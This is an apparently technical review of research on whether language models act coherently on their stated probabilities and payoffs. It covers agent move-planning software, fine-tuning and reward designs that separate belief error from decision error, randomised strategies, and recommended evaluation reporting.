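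These results are weaker evidence for expected-utility calculation than they look. The 120 fruit problems are combinations of the same seven fruits, scored by one year's prices and yields, so a method that ranked the seven fruits well would get nearly all of them right. The probabilities also contributed little. In a smaller version of the fruit test, GPT-4 scored 60.0% with its own forecasts and 58.3% when every value was treated as equally likely, a difference of two problems out of 120. The gap was larger for Claude 3, at 40.8% against 32.5%. The gain seems to come mostly from making the model compare specific futures, though all of these models are now old.

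In *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026), the user writes the objective as a formula and the model estimates each component separately. The method applies only where expected utility can be written as sums and products of those components.

The best recent evidence comes from Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, who let software choose the moves of an agent that meets the same situations repeatedly. The software estimates the cost $c(s,a)$ of each move $a$ in situation $s$, and the probability of each situation $s'$ that could follow. It then finds the moves with the lowest expected total cost,

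$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

In a simulated coding task with known probabilities, a language model that chose each move itself took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes per task. When software chose the moves using the model's own probability estimates, each task took 29.9 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. The estimates were good enough, but the model lost 7% to 9% of its time by not making the best use of them.

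The gains were much larger when agents helped simulated customers fix their phones, but little of that gain came from optimisation. In one set of 114 cases, Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 on its own and 102 with the software choosing most moves. It still solved 97 when the software made its checks in random order. Qwen's usual mistake was to pass the customer to a human while checks remained, and any program that kept checking would have avoided it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111 of these cases alone and 113 with the software.

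The software also made results more repeatable. Without it, in another set, Qwen succeeded in 67% of attempts but solved only 40% of cases on all three tries. With it, Qwen solved 93% of cases on all three. The 40% would have been 30% if every case had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, so some cases were consistently harder than others. The method helped little with repairing code, where most of the work is writing and few moves can be decided in advance.

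### When the stated belief leaves something out

In the diagnosis tasks of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues found that models' actions carried information about the patient that their stated probabilities lacked. A program that replaces the model's action with one calculated only from its stated probability discards this information.

In the earlier invented group of 200 students, everyone receives a stated probability of 0.30. The model recommends support for 54 of the 60 who drop out and 70 of the 140 who stay. Under the outside calculation, every student gets support because 0.30 is above the threshold, and the total loss is 140 × 100 = 14,000. The model's own recommendations lead to a smaller loss of 6 × 1,000 + 70 × 100 = 13,000, even though 76 of them contradict the stated probability.

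A tester with data on past outcomes can improve the risk estimate by using both the model's reported risk and its recommendation. Here, this gives a risk of 44% for students the model would support and 8% for the others. Applying the threshold to these estimates reproduces the model's better choices. A tester without outcome data can pool several reports instead. Pooling probably matters less for the most capable models, since Smolin and Wilder found that their single reports summarize their beliefs well.

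### Fine-tuning on the model's own beliefs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the six small models they had tested, using example replies that paired each model's own average belief with the best response to that belief. The examples did not depend on whether the student in the case had actually dropped out, so the training taught the models to be coherent but not to forecast more accurately. A model that gave the struggling student a 2% risk of dropping out would learn to state 2% and withhold support.

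One version of the training used only a probability and an action. The other used reasoning, which consisted of one of the model's own explanations of its probability followed by a worked comparison of the payoffs. After training with reasoning, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models contradicted their stated beliefs in fewer than 2% of decisions when the payoffs came in a familiar form, compared with 5% to 8% with step-by-step prompts alone.

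The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing payoffs. Yamin and colleagues tested the latter by leaving whole groups of descriptions, such as both kinds of bet, out of training. On those descriptions, models trained on short answers still erred 16% to 43% of the time. Three of the six models trained on reasoning did worse than they had before training with a step-by-step prompt. They may have learned to complete familiar calculations more than to work out which numbers are the costs.

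Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. Training on short answers reduced how much mentioning payoffs shifted beliefs, from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12, after allowing for sampling noise. New payoff descriptions raised the remaining shift by at most 0.02, while new subjects doubled or tripled it.

The researchers also tested whether models notice that a cost is missing. In one version of the student's case, a sentence saying that support takes about 45 minutes replaces the cost of unnecessary support. The threshold is then $c/(c+1{,}000)$ with $c$ unknown, so it could be almost anything between 0 and 1. The correct reply is to name the missing cost and make no decision. Models had to classify each case as complete or as missing a particular cost, and untrained models answering immediately were right in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training on short answers raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model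 and at least 93% for the others.

However, those models still misapplied the payoffs in 12% to 27% of complete cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore built a router in which one trained model checks for missing costs and passes complete cases to a second model trained only to decide. For five of the six models, the pair beat every single-model approach and handled 88% to 99% of all cases correctly. For the smallest Gemma model, it came within two percentage points of the best single-model approach.

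These error rates come from answers sampled at temperature 0.7, so they include both noise and systematic error. Training on one fixed answer per case probably makes the choices more consistent and more often correct. Comparing majority-vote answers before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from reducing noise and how much from reducing systematic error.

### Rewarding beliefs, decisions or both

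Reinforcement learning lets a model try several answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Sun and colleagues, who split regret into belief loss and an optimisation residual, used it to train Qwen3 8B on problems with known probabilities. They rewarded a reported probability $\hat p$ by its closeness to the true one, and an action by how little it lost:

$$r_{\text{belief}}=1-(\hat p-p^*)^2,\qquad r_{\text{decision}}=1-\frac{R_{\text{total}}}{M},$$

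where $M$ is the largest loss a wrong action could cause. They compared four kinds of training: on beliefs only, on decisions only, on a half-and-half mix of separate belief and decision problems, and on a sequence. In the sequence, the model first earned the belief reward, then saw the costs and earned a second reward for acting on the probability it had just reported.

The next table shows changes in average regret, as a share of $M$, in a task where the model decided whether to issue a hail warning. The first three columns of numbers come from asking for the belief and the action in separate conversations, and the last comes from asking for the action straight after the belief.

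| Trained on | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret | Total regret, belief stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decisions | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Separate mix | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Belief, then matching action | −0.136 | +0.128 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

The last row shows why better beliefs need not improve decisions. Total regret depends only on the actions, so if the reports improve and the actions stay the same, belief loss falls and the residual rises by the same amount. That nearly happened here, where belief loss fell by 0.136 but total regret fell by only 0.008. The model had learned to act on a probability stated in the conversation, and the separate conversation didn't include one.

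Decision training had the reverse problem. The model learned which weather called for a warning but not how to state the risk. When asked for a probability first, it gave a poor one and apparently acted on it, and so lost most of the improvement. Its actions were much better after training, but they agreed with its separately reported beliefs 12 percentage points less often than before, so a tester who counted only contradictions would have judged the training harmful.

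No reward was best everywhere. On tables of past cases, belief training reduced regret more than decision training (0.031 against 0.015 with separate conversations). On clinical notes, decision training reduced regret far more than belief training (0.180 against 0.025). The separate mix was the most consistent, reducing regret by 0.042 to 0.159 across all three tasks and both ways of asking. Its gains on the tables were about the same at cost ratios that Sun and colleagues left out of training. They repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with broadly similar results, but neither model is close to the current frontier.

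True probabilities are rarely available outside such tests, but the belief reward can use outcomes instead. If $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, then

$$E\big[(\hat p-y)^2\big]=(\hat p-p^*)^2+p^*(1-p^*).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so scoring against outcomes favours the same answer on average, though each reward is much noisier.

### When randomness is wanted

These remedies do harm when a decision calls for a random choice. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. If the first player shows heads 80% of the time, an opponent who notices will always show tails, and the first player will lose 0.6 points a round on average. A player who shows each side half the time can't be exploited. When both players do this, heads and tails have equal expected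 utility, so even the strict standard allows choosing between them at random.

Taking a majority vote over several runs distorts a mixed strategy. If the right strategy is to choose one action 60% of the time, the majority of five runs will choose it 68% of the time, and the majority of a large enough number of runs will choose it almost always. Raising the temperature does not reliably produce a mixed strategy either, since Gemma chose the more likely letter every time in Foster's experiment with stated probabilities. It is safer to have the model or a program calculate the probabilities and then use a random number generator to select the action.

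Randomising can also protect a chooser who doesn't know which utility function applies. Suppose one action is worth 1 under the first of two utility functions and 0 under the second, and another action is worth the reverse. Either action alone guarantees an expected utility of only 0, while a coin flip between them guarantees 0.5. Yamin and colleagues note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that perturbed utility maximisers include choosers who maximise their worst case in this way. Neither reason applies to the adviser, who faces no opponent and knows the costs.

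### What to report

An evaluator's report should let readers distinguish noise from systematic incoherence and see how much loss each causes. The entries below describe a hypothetical test of 200 cases that use the student's belief and costs. The model errs 20% of the time in 160 cases and 90% of the time in the other 40, the same mix as in the earlier majority voting example.

| Item | Example |
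|---|---|
| Settings | Model version and date; temperature 1, fixed by the service; no truncation; medium reasoning effort |
| Repetitions | 25 fresh conversations per prompt |
| Shift in belief when payoffs appear | 0.08, against a sampling-noise floor of 0.05 |
| Error rate in single runs | 34% |
| Error rate of the majority action | 20% |
| Majority error by framing | 12% as costs, 28% as bets |
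| Value lost per decision | 78 in single runs, 46 after a majority vote |

The two values lost show that voting would save 32 per decision and leave 46 for some other remedy to address.

Margins of error should be based on the number of cases, because repeated runs of the same case tend to have the same errors. Althoubi accounts for this by resampling whole problems instead of single answers. In the imaginary test, treating all 5,000 runs as independent would give a margin of 1.3 percentage points on the single-run error rate. The correct margin is about 4 points, and more runs per case would barely reduce it.

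When the report compares a remedy with a plain majority vote, it should count the errors the remedy fixes separately from the errors it introduces. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls these rescues and regressions. A remedy with 30 rescues and 25 regressions has the same net gain as one with 5 rescues and no regressions, but it makes 25 decisions worse, and in the student's case each of those loses 230.
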